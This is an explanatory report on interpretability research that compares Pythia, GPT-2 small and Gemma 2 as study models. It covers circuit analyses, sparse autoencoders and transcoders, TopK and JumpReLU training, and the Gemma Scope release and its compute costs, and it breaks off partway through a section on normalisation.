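Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes training each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. The eight models trained on each dataset received the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens per model. EleutherAI released all 16 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

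Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of its weights from different points in training. One is from before training began, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text used in every training step, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up the text the model was trained on in between.

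Pythia made new kinds of experiment possible. Vig and colleagues had found the parts of GPT-2 that link "nurse" with "she", but they could not test how the training text had produced that link. Biderman's team tested the effect of training text on gender bias by repeating the last 7% or 21% of Pythia's training from late checkpoints, with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the models' scores on a benchmark for gender bias. The team also found that a passage's place in the training order does not affect the chance that a model memorises it.

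EleutherAI put consistency between the sizes ahead of performance. In GPT-2, each MLP reads the residual stream after the attention block in the same layer has added to it. In Pythia, the two blocks read the same vector and work in parallel:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

This speeds up the training of large models, but developers generally advised against it for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI used it at every size and expected the small models to perform worse, but they did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

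Pythia 160M closely resembles GPT-2 small, with the same depth and width and the same 85 million parameters outside its embedding tables. Its total parameter count is higher because it has separate tables for reading tokens and producing logits, whereas GPT-2 uses one table for both. Biderman and colleagues kept the tables separate because earlier work had suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

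### Circuits across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used Pythia to test whether a circuit found in one fully trained model also exists in larger models and at other stages of training. They chose four simple tasks already studied in other models. Two of them, IOI and greater-than, were familiar from GPT-2 small. The others were subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" needs "are") and pronoun gender ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" needs "he").

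They looked for a circuit at every checkpoint of the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. That meant thousands of searches, far too many for ACDC, so they scored the connections with a form of edge attribution patching. They then kept the highest-scoring connections, looking for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on roughly the same amount of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned IOI. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned it at about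 the same pace as Pythia 160M.

Individual heads were much less stable than the models' performance. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a type that makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it up. The final checkpoint alone would not have revealed head 5.9's earlier role.

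To see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the IOI circuit with path patching:

1. how much of the answer depends on name mover and copy suppression heads;
2. how much the S-inhibition heads contribute to the input of those heads;
3. how much induction and duplicate token heads contribute to the input of the S-inhibition heads.

Each score is the effect of knocking out the named heads, as a share of the effect of knocking out everything that could have influenced that step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

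The circuits differed in some details. Pythia 160M's circuit lacked the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small on this task because they lower the correct name's logit, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's logit. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

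This is the best evidence from the period that work on one small model can apply to others. But small models can do all the tasks tested, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks may well show different trends. The path-patching scores also measure how much of the effect comes from types of attention head that researchers already knew, so at a score of 55%, almost half of it could come from something else. And because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text, some of the similarity between sizes may come from the data, which researchers could not rule out using Pythia alone.

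### SAEs on Pythia

In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) reported SAEs for the residual streams of Pythia 70M and 410M. All three lead authors were affiliated with EleutherAI, which may be why they chose Pythia. The following month, Anthropic published its own SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a one-layer model. Nanda calls Anthropic's paper foundational in his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, but his main criticism is that the model had only one layer. In a one-layer model, the latents feed straight into the logits, so it is not very surprising that they behave like simple directions.

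Cunningham's SAEs were simple even for their time. The decoder was the transpose of the encoder matrix, which halved the memory needed. For some experiments, the team trained on only about 7 million activations. To score each latent, they had GPT-4 label it, then had a language model use the label to predict the latent's activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

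The results were mixed. Among the first five latents in one SAE, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while another that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the description was no help. On average, latents scored higher than single entries of the residual stream or directions from older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

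Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what the model does. They ran Pythia 410M on two IOI sentences with different indirect objects and edited the stream at layer 11 in the first run:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at one position, $f_j$ is the direction of latent *j*, $c_j$ and $\bar c_j$ are its activity on the two sentences, and *F* is the set of latents changed. This is activation patching with latents in place of heads. Moving the model's predictions towards those for the second sentence took fewer changes with latents than with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. The task came from work on GPT-2 small, but the test was run on a different model.

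### Circuits made of latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built whole circuits out of latents. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of all six layers of Pythia 70M, with 32,768 latents per SAE. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, they treated the reconstruction error as a component too. These errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance.

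To find the important latents, they estimated the effect of changing each one from its value on a clean prompt to its value on an altered prompt:

$$\text{effect} \approx \overline{\nabla_a m}\cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The metric *m* could be how much higher the model scores "are" than "is". Its gradient measures how much *m* changes when the activation changes slightly, and $\overline{\nabla_a m}$ is the average of that gradient over ten points between the two values. Averaging takes more compute than using a single gradient but is more accurate in early layers, and it was practical for Marks's team because the model was small.

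On subject-verb agreement, latent circuits with fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because their circuits also include error terms, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the error terms for the residual stream sharply reduced performance. The hand-labelled circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 components and accounted for only 21% of performance.

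In their most practical experiment, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses. The training biographies covered only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender, and it learned to do so. To correct this, they used a method they call SHIFT: they found the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged by eye that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and switched those off. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of biographies, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

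| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Worst group" is the lowest accuracy at predicting profession among four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses). The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Nanda was especially excited by this result because it looked like the start of a real use for SAEs.

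All of this work used Pythia 70M, the smallest model in the suite. Marks and colleagues say that training SAEs is the main bottleneck for larger models. Even for this model, each SAE has about 34 million parameters, so the 18 SAEs for its six layers have about 600 million, more than eight times as many as the model. They left the problem to others because they expected that more SAEs for large open models would become public.

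### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

Others did release SAEs, but at first mostly for another small model, GPT-2 small. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published 12 that covered the residual stream at every layer of the model. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), he says that the model is not very capable but has "some kind of 'prototypical object of study' property". In other words, he chose it because other researchers had already studied it heavily.

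Each SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream. Each one reads the stream just before a different layer, so the first SAE's input is only the token and position embeddings. About 12 latents are active per token in the first SAE, compared with about 71 in the one before the tenth layer. When Bloom replaced the stream with an SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

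The set was also cheap to train. Bloom had recently spent 20 hours training one SAE with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, which he thought might cost about $10 on a rented graphics card. The new SAEs took about three hours each on 300 million tokens. At the same hourly rate, each would cost about $1.50, and all 12 would cost about $18.

He put much of the improvement down to ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic for reviving dead latents, which no longer activate on any text. Within a day, someone pointed out a bug in his implementation. Further tests showed that it had not worked as intended, and that there were fewer dead latents partly because he had made the SAEs smaller. The SAEs were still good, but researchers knew little yet about how to train them, and a mistake like this wasted less compute on GPT-2 small than it would have on a larger model.

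### Neuronpedia and SAELens

A file of 24,576 unlabeled latents is hard to use without a way to browse them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had created Neuronpedia in 2023, originally for browsing neurons, and he added Bloom's SAEs soon after their release. They still have the label he gave them, RES-JB, for "residuals by Joseph Bloom". In March 2024 the site added an API so researchers could get the same data from their own code.

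Every latent on Neuronpedia has its own page and link. The page shows:

- the passages on which the latent is most active, with the relevant tokens marked;
- the output tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most;
- its activation density, meaning how often and how strongly it activates across a large sample of text;
- a short description, often written by a language model;
- a box where users can enter their own text and see whether the latent responds.

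The list of output tokens comes from the weights alone. Multiplying the latent's decoder direction by $W_U$, the matrix from the logit lens, gives the latent's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary, apart from the final normalisation. One latent that Bloom found in layer 2 raises the logits of the first names of American presidents.

As Bloom warned, such pages can mislead because they mainly show the passages that activate a latent most strongly. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". It can get a high score for the description "stop" even though it ignores most uses of the word. The box for testing custom text helps because readers can try "stop" in other sentences.

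Bloom released his training code along with the SAEs, though he called the codebase "pretty crazy right now". One command loaded the SAE, the model and a supply of activations, and a tutorial showed how to use them with TransformerLens. This code grew into SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs and loading those that others have released. Loading an SAE requires a record of exactly where in the model it belongs. For Bloom's first SAE, Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page gives this location as a TransformerLens hook, and also lists the training text and the length of the training passages, 128 tokens.

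SAELens and Neuronpedia could have supported Pythia equally well, but Bloom built the early code around GPT-2 small, so newcomers found an SAE, a tutorial and thousands of browsable latents ready for that model.

### Attention SAEs and transcoders

Other researchers extended the collection to the rest of GPT-2 small. Connor Kissane, Rob Krzyzanowski and their colleagues had trained SAEs on the attention outputs of a two-layer model, and in early 2024 they did the same for GPT-2 small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) reports that they found interpretable latents in every layer with few changes to their method.

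*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention layers of GPT-2 small. The input was the outputs of a layer's 12 heads joined end to end, before the model mixes them together. Each head supplies 64 of the 768 entries, so every latent's direction splits into 12 pieces, and the longest piece shows which head contributes most. The team used this to examine the top ten latents for each of the model's 144 heads. The early layers mostly handled single tokens, pairs of tokens and syntax, the middle layers handled more abstract features, and the last layer handled grammar again. The team gave every head at least a rough label, though ten latents may not cover everything a head does.

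MLPs were harder to analyze. An SAE can show which latents are active before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one set into the other, because any two latents are connected through thousands of neurons whose response depends on the input. Patching on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames also activate it.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced each MLP with a transcoder. The contribution of latent *i* in layer *l* to latent *j* in a later layer *l′*, at the same token, is then

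$$z_i^{(l)} \left( d_i^{(l)} \cdot e_j^{(l')} \right)$$

where $z_i$ is the first latent's activity, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ is the direction the second latent reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The part in brackets is a fixed number that a researcher can compute from the weights, without running the model on any text.

The team used the same idea to find which tokens activate a latent directly, comparing its reading direction with every token's embedding. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

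Dunefsky's team trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on Pythia 410M and 1.4B, which let them check that the method worked at several sizes. In a blind test on Pythia 410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE, too small a difference to favour either. For a detailed circuit analysis, they returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where they could compare their results with an earlier explanation. Nanda later wrote that reading circuits from the weights alone was still difficult, because many pairs of latents are strongly connected in the weights but never activate on the same text.

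### OpenAI's TopK SAEs

In June 2024, OpenAI changed how SAEs keep most of their latents inactive. Until then most SAEs had used an L1 penalty, the λ term in the training formula. The penalty has two drawbacks. A researcher who wants about 50 active latents per token has to try different values of λ until one gives the right number. The penalty also makes active latents too weak. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and should have an activity of 2. Training then minimises

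$$(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

which is smallest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.4, the latent settles at 1.8, even if its direction is exactly right.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and set the number of active latents directly:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2$$

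The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. If *k* is 3 and the values are 5.1, 0.3, 2.2, −1.0 and 1.7, it keeps 5.1, 2.2 and 1.7. L0 is therefore always *k*, and no penalty shrinks the values it keeps. In OpenAI's tests, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs with the same L0, and the gap widened as the SAEs grew.

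OpenAI also reduced the number of dead latents, which could otherwise reach 90% in a large SAE. It initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second training objective that used dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with that SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, so even a large, carefully trained SAE was losing much of what GPT-4 uses. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. High scores on that measure are easy to get because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive.

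Outside researchers could only look at the GPT-4 latents in a viewer. OpenAI released its code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small so that they could run their own experiments. It had developed and tested many of the same methods on that model, which dated from 2019, and the release gave outside researchers another reason to use it.

One drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. A later version, BatchTopK, sets only the average number per token across a batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested it on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. TopK may also find less repeatable latents. In one comparison on GPT-2 small with about 130 active latents, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that TopK explained more of the variance than an L1-style SAE (94% against 91%) but scored lower on one measure of agreement between separate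 training runs (0.71 against 0.87). GPT-2 small was still commonly used to test new SAEs more than seven years after its release. *Beyond SAEs* is from October 2026, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, also ran its main language-model experiment on GPT-2 small.

### Why Pythia shared the role

The licence can't explain why Pythia didn't replace GPT-2 small, since anyone could use and modify either one. Compute doesn't explain it well either, because Pythia 70M needed less than GPT-2 small to run and Pythia 160M needed about the same.

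Task performance explains part of it. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia matched OPT and BLOOM, two other open model families of the time, on a range of benchmarks. But Pythia 70M, which had the most complete set of SAEs in the suite, has less than a quarter of GPT-2 small's parameters outside the embeddings. Tigges and colleagues left it out of their detailed IOI analysis because it never learned the task. Anyone who wanted to use SAE latents to study the IOI circuit, the best known in the field, needed a larger Pythia model or GPT-2 small, and by 2024 GPT-2 small had the SAEs.

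GPT-2 small also had more ready-made SAEs than Pythia. Neuronpedia lists six releases for GPT-2 small but only one for the whole Pythia suite, which covers just the 70M model trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The site doesn't include every published SAE, but many researchers looked there first.

Pythia's range of model sizes, its main strength, may have made this worse, though this is an inference. An SAE trained on one Pythia model can't be used on the next size up, so work on Pythia was spread over many models. Cunningham used the 70M and 410M models, Marks the 70M, and Dunefsky the 410M and 1.4B. By contrast, Bloom, Kissane, Dunefsky and OpenAI all added to the work available for GPT-2 small.

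Pythia also had no official chat version. Other groups made instruction-tuned versions, such as Databricks's Dolly 2.0, but none became a common subject for SAEs. This can't have given GPT-2 small an advantage over Pythia, since it had no official chat version either. The lack of one probably mattered more later, when researchers wanted to study refusals and other behaviour of chat models.

Researchers kept using Pythia when they needed several comparable models. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on all the layers of a model at once. They mainly used Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and included GPT-2 small only as a comparison. They found that in larger models, the residual stream changes less from one layer to the next and latents are more often active in several layers.

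### Why Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did not become the standard

Far more capable open models were available throughout this period. Meta released Llama 2 7B in July 2023, and Mistral AI released Mistral 7B that September, both with chat versions. Researchers were already studying circuits in models of that size. Tigges and colleagues cite work on 7-billion-parameter models before and after fine-tuning. Neither Llama 2 7B nor Mistral 7B became the standard model for training SAEs, which suggests that capability did not decide the choice.

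Licences are again a poor explanation. Llama 2 came with Meta's own terms, but Mistral 7B had the same Apache 2.0 licence as Pythia and did not become the standard either.

The compute required is a more convincing explanation. Both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream, as in Bloom's set, one SAE would have about 1.07 billion parameters, 28 times as many as one of his. A set covering every layer would have about 76 times as many parameters as his 12 SAEs combined. Running the model to collect activations would also take more than 50 times as much compute per token. And 32 latents per dimension might not have been enough, because Gao and colleagues found, in models related to GPT-4, that larger models need more latents to reconstruct activations equally well.

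Still, even a hundred times Bloom's cost would have been only about $1,800. This rough estimate suggests that a funded group could have paid for one full set. The trial runs would probably have cost more. Bloom expected to have to retune the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the amount of training text for any new model, and each attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model would have cost far more than on GPT-2 small. Large companies could afford this. Nanda mentions in his reading list that his team at Google DeepMind had trained SAEs on Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model.

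No widely used set of SAEs appeared for either Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. As of late 2026, Neuronpedia covers more than 40 models, but neither of these. Without a shared set, every team that wanted latents for these models had to train its own SAEs.

Rapid changes in method may also have discouraged people from training SAEs on larger models, though no source from the period gives this as a reason. The usual way to train an SAE changed several times between September 2023 and June 2024, and Bloom cut his own training time from 20 hours to three in about a week. If a group had spent heavily on SAEs for a 7-billion-parameter model in late 2023, those SAEs would have been outdated within months.

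## Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope release, 2024

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a shared suite of SAEs for the open-weights Gemma 2 models. Nobody had made such a suite for Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. Google released the smallest Gemma 2 model, Gemma 2 2B, on the same day, having released the 9B and 27B versions in June. Google DeepMind wanted Gemma 2 to become a research standard, which OpenAI had never set out to do with GPT-2 small. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the aim as making Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

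### What the suite contains

The main set in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many latents probably overlap. Most of these SAEs come from training two sizes at three sites in every layer of two models, which makes 156 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 252 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The team released each one at several levels of sparsity, so the full download holds over 2,000 SAEs.

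The three sites in each layer are:

- the joined outputs of the attention heads, as in the attention SAEs for GPT-2 small;
- the output of the MLP, after normalisation, which is exactly what the MLP adds to the residual stream;
- the residual stream after the MLP has added to it.

The remaining SAEs cover only the residual stream at chosen layers. In the table, 16K means 16,384 latents, 1M means 1,048,576 latents, and layer numbers start from zero.

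| Model | All layers, all three sites | Residual stream at chosen layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16K, 65K | 32K, 131K, 262K and 524K (layer 12); 1M (layers 5, 12, 19) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16K, 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K and 524K (layer 20); 1M (layers 9, 20, 31) |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 131K (layers 10, 22, 34) |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | None | 16K, 131K (layers 9, 20, 31) |

The SAEs at layers 12 and 20 come in many sizes so that researchers can study feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE seems to break up into several more specialised latents in a larger one. The team also trained one set of transcoders, for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B.

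Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs throughout the model so that researchers could study circuits. A circuit runs through attention blocks and MLPs in many layers, and tracing it through latents requires an SAE at each of those places. Most earlier SAEs for modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer. The team hoped others would use the suite to scale up the latent circuit analysis that Marks and colleagues had done on Pythia 70M.

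The suite also came with a tutorial and an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, which Bloom, Lin and Tigges helped make. These resources were available for Gemma 2 2B on the day it was released, whereas those for GPT-2 small had accumulated gradually.

### How JumpReLU works

The Gemma Scope SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had introduced it for SAEs earlier in July to address a weakness of the ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

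Let *u* be the encoder's value for one latent before the activation function. Suppose the latent represents cats, and *u* is 2.0 on the word "kitten" and 0.4 on an unrelated word. A ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the latent is active on the unrelated word too. Training could lower the latent's bias by 0.5, which would bring the unrelated word to zero, but it would also reduce "kitten" to 1.5, so the SAE would reconstruct too weak a signal.

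JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold θ:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With θ = 0.5, the unrelated word gives 0 and "kitten" still gives 2.0. TopK also leaves active values unchanged, but with JumpReLU the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

The team trained the SAEs to minimise

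$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. This L0 penalty charges the same λ for every active latent however strong it is, so it avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

The penalty does affect whether a latent should be active at all. In the simplest case, only one latent is relevant and its direction has length 1. Switching the latent off at activity *u* then adds *u*² to the reconstruction error and removes a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.4, the two are equal at *u* = √0.4, or about 0.63. Below that, switching the latent off reduces the total loss, so 0.63 is the best threshold.

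This threshold, θ, is hard to learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a parameter according to how the loss changes when the parameter moves a tiny amount. Suppose a latent's values on three tokens are 0.3, 0.9 and 2.0. Moving θ from 0.60 to 0.61 changes nothing, because none of the values lies in that range. The gradient is therefore zero, and training would never move the threshold.

Over a very large number of tokens, however, a few values do lie between 0.60 and 0.61, and the average loss changes smoothly as θ moves past them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the gradient of that average:

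$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta\, d\cdot(h - \hat h)\,\big|\,u = \theta\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p(\theta)$$

Here *d* is the latent's decoder direction and *p*(θ) measures how often *u* falls close to the threshold. The first term in the large brackets is the reconstruction quality lost by switching off a latent right at its threshold, and λ is the penalty removed. Training lowers the threshold if the first term is larger than λ and raises it if λ is larger.

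The team can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from each batch, using only tokens where *u* lies within a narrow window around θ. The technique is a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient where the true one is zero. Too narrow a window captures too few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while too wide a window includes tokens that carry little information about the threshold. The team settled on a width of 0.001, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length was 1. If one token in a thousand falls inside the window, a batch of 4,096 tokens supplies about four.

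Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, their earlier design, which uses a separate step to decide whether a latent is active. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which design each came from, and found the three designs about equally interpretable. JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131K latents.

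The team called the design "a mild improvement", which fits these results. They formally compared it on only one model, though early trials on Pythia gave very similar results. Gemma Scope was useful to other researchers mostly because of its coverage, and TopK SAEs at the same sites would probably have been almost as useful.

### How well the SAEs reconstruct Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues used two measures of quality. The first is delta loss, the rise in the model's loss that Bloom had also measured on GPT-2 small, when an SAE's output replaces the true activation. The second is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

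$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 1.

FVU and delta loss both improve as more latents become active, and at a given L0, larger SAEs do better. FVU is roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss is consistently higher for the residual stream. This is probably because the stream carries all the information about the text that later layers receive, while one MLP or attention block adds only a small part of it. If an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the stream, a 20% error in that output is a 2% error in the stream. A low delta loss at an MLP is therefore weaker evidence of a good SAE than the same delta loss in the residual stream.

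The SAEs' performance also varies with the type of text. On the Pile, delta loss was lowest for a collection of formulaic mathematics problems and highest for Europarl, a multilingual record of the European Parliament. The SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Reconstruction error is close to zero for the first few tokens of a passage and then rises quickly, so results from very short prompts may make an SAE look more accurate than it is.

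Lieberum and colleagues also tested how well SAEs trained on the base model work on a chat model. They generated 1,024 responses with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared the base SAEs with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more, though the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already had, and adds some new ones with little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, researchers can use the base suite on chat models for many purposes, but it may lack the latents most relevant to studying chat training.

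At the same L0, the Gemma Scope transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible causes, including a coding error in either project, training differences, and Gemma 2's different type of MLP, but they did not establish which was responsible.

All of these scores measure reconstruction, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had no agreed way to measure how good an SAE's latents are.

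### The cost, and what a university group could have done

Training Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. According to the announcement, it also took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for the larger model that helped teach it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, these comparisons give similar totals of about 6.3 × 10²² and 6.7 × 10²² operations.

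An Nvidia A100, a common graphics card in university clusters in 2024, can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, producing Gemma Scope would take one card about 140,000 hours, or a server with eight cards about two years. Renting the cards at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000.

Storage was as large a problem. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing the whole collection would cost about $450,000 a month. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B also requires reading more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the processors busy. The team built shared servers so that several training runs could use the same data as it was read from disk.

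Google DeepMind stored the activations because it expected to train many SAEs on them with different settings, and found storage much cheaper than rerunning the model each time. A group that already knew which settings it wanted could have trained on activations as the model produced them, without storing them.

Training a much smaller suite would have cost an estimated $300. At the speed assumed above, an A100 would take about four hours to train an SAE with 16K latents on 4 billion tokens from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Training one for each of the 26 layers would take about 105 hours, and running the model to produce the activations would add roughly 40. The real cost would be higher, because the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data when the SAE is small, and the estimate covers only one sparsity level and assumes no failed runs. Even at ten times the estimate, many university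 groups could have afforded it.

The larger SAEs were harder for outside groups to match. Google DeepMind reported that training a 131K SAE for Gemma 2 9B took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which is about a day for 8 billion tokens. An outside group could reasonably have trained one such SAE, but the suite has them for 126 places in the model, at several sparsity levels each. Google DeepMind also trained the SAEs on text like that used to train the first Gemma models. Google has not published that text, so outside groups could not use it.

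### How Gemma 2 2B differs from GPT-2 small

Gemma 2 2B can do far more than GPT-2 small. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) reports that it scored 52.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25%, and 60.4% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Google trained the model on 2 trillion tokens to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. Google also released an instruction-tuned version, which people in blind comparisons rated slightly above a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers could now look for the mechanisms behind factual recall across many subjects, or behind a refusal, in a model small enough for a single graphics card. Gemma 2 2B still failed most school mathematics problems, solving 24.3% of those in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 68.6% for Gemma 2 9B.

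In exchange, the model is harder to take apart.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 144 (12 in each of 12 layers) | 208 (8 in each of 26 layers) |
| Entries per head | 64 | 256 |
| Neurons per MLP | 3,072 | 9,216 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 256,128 |
| Normalisation | Before each block | Before and after each block |
| Position information | Added once, at the start | Applied in every attention block |
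| Attention span | All 1,024 tokens | Alternately 4,096 and 8,192 tokens |
| Final logits | No limit | Between −30 and 30 |

The number of heads has grown less than the number of layers, so a manual search like the one for the IOI circuit would cover fewer than 1.5 times as many heads as in GPT-2 small. But each head is four times as large and may do more. Pairs of heads also share keys and values, so changing one value vector affects both heads.

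The MLPs are gated, which means that a neuron's activity is the product of two separate readings of the residual stream. Two input matrices therefore determine what a neuron responds to, where GPT-2 small has one. (The neuron count in *Gemma 2* is 18,432, which matches the published number of parameters only if it counts both readings.)

#### Normalisation

Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that only divides a vector by the typical size of its entries:

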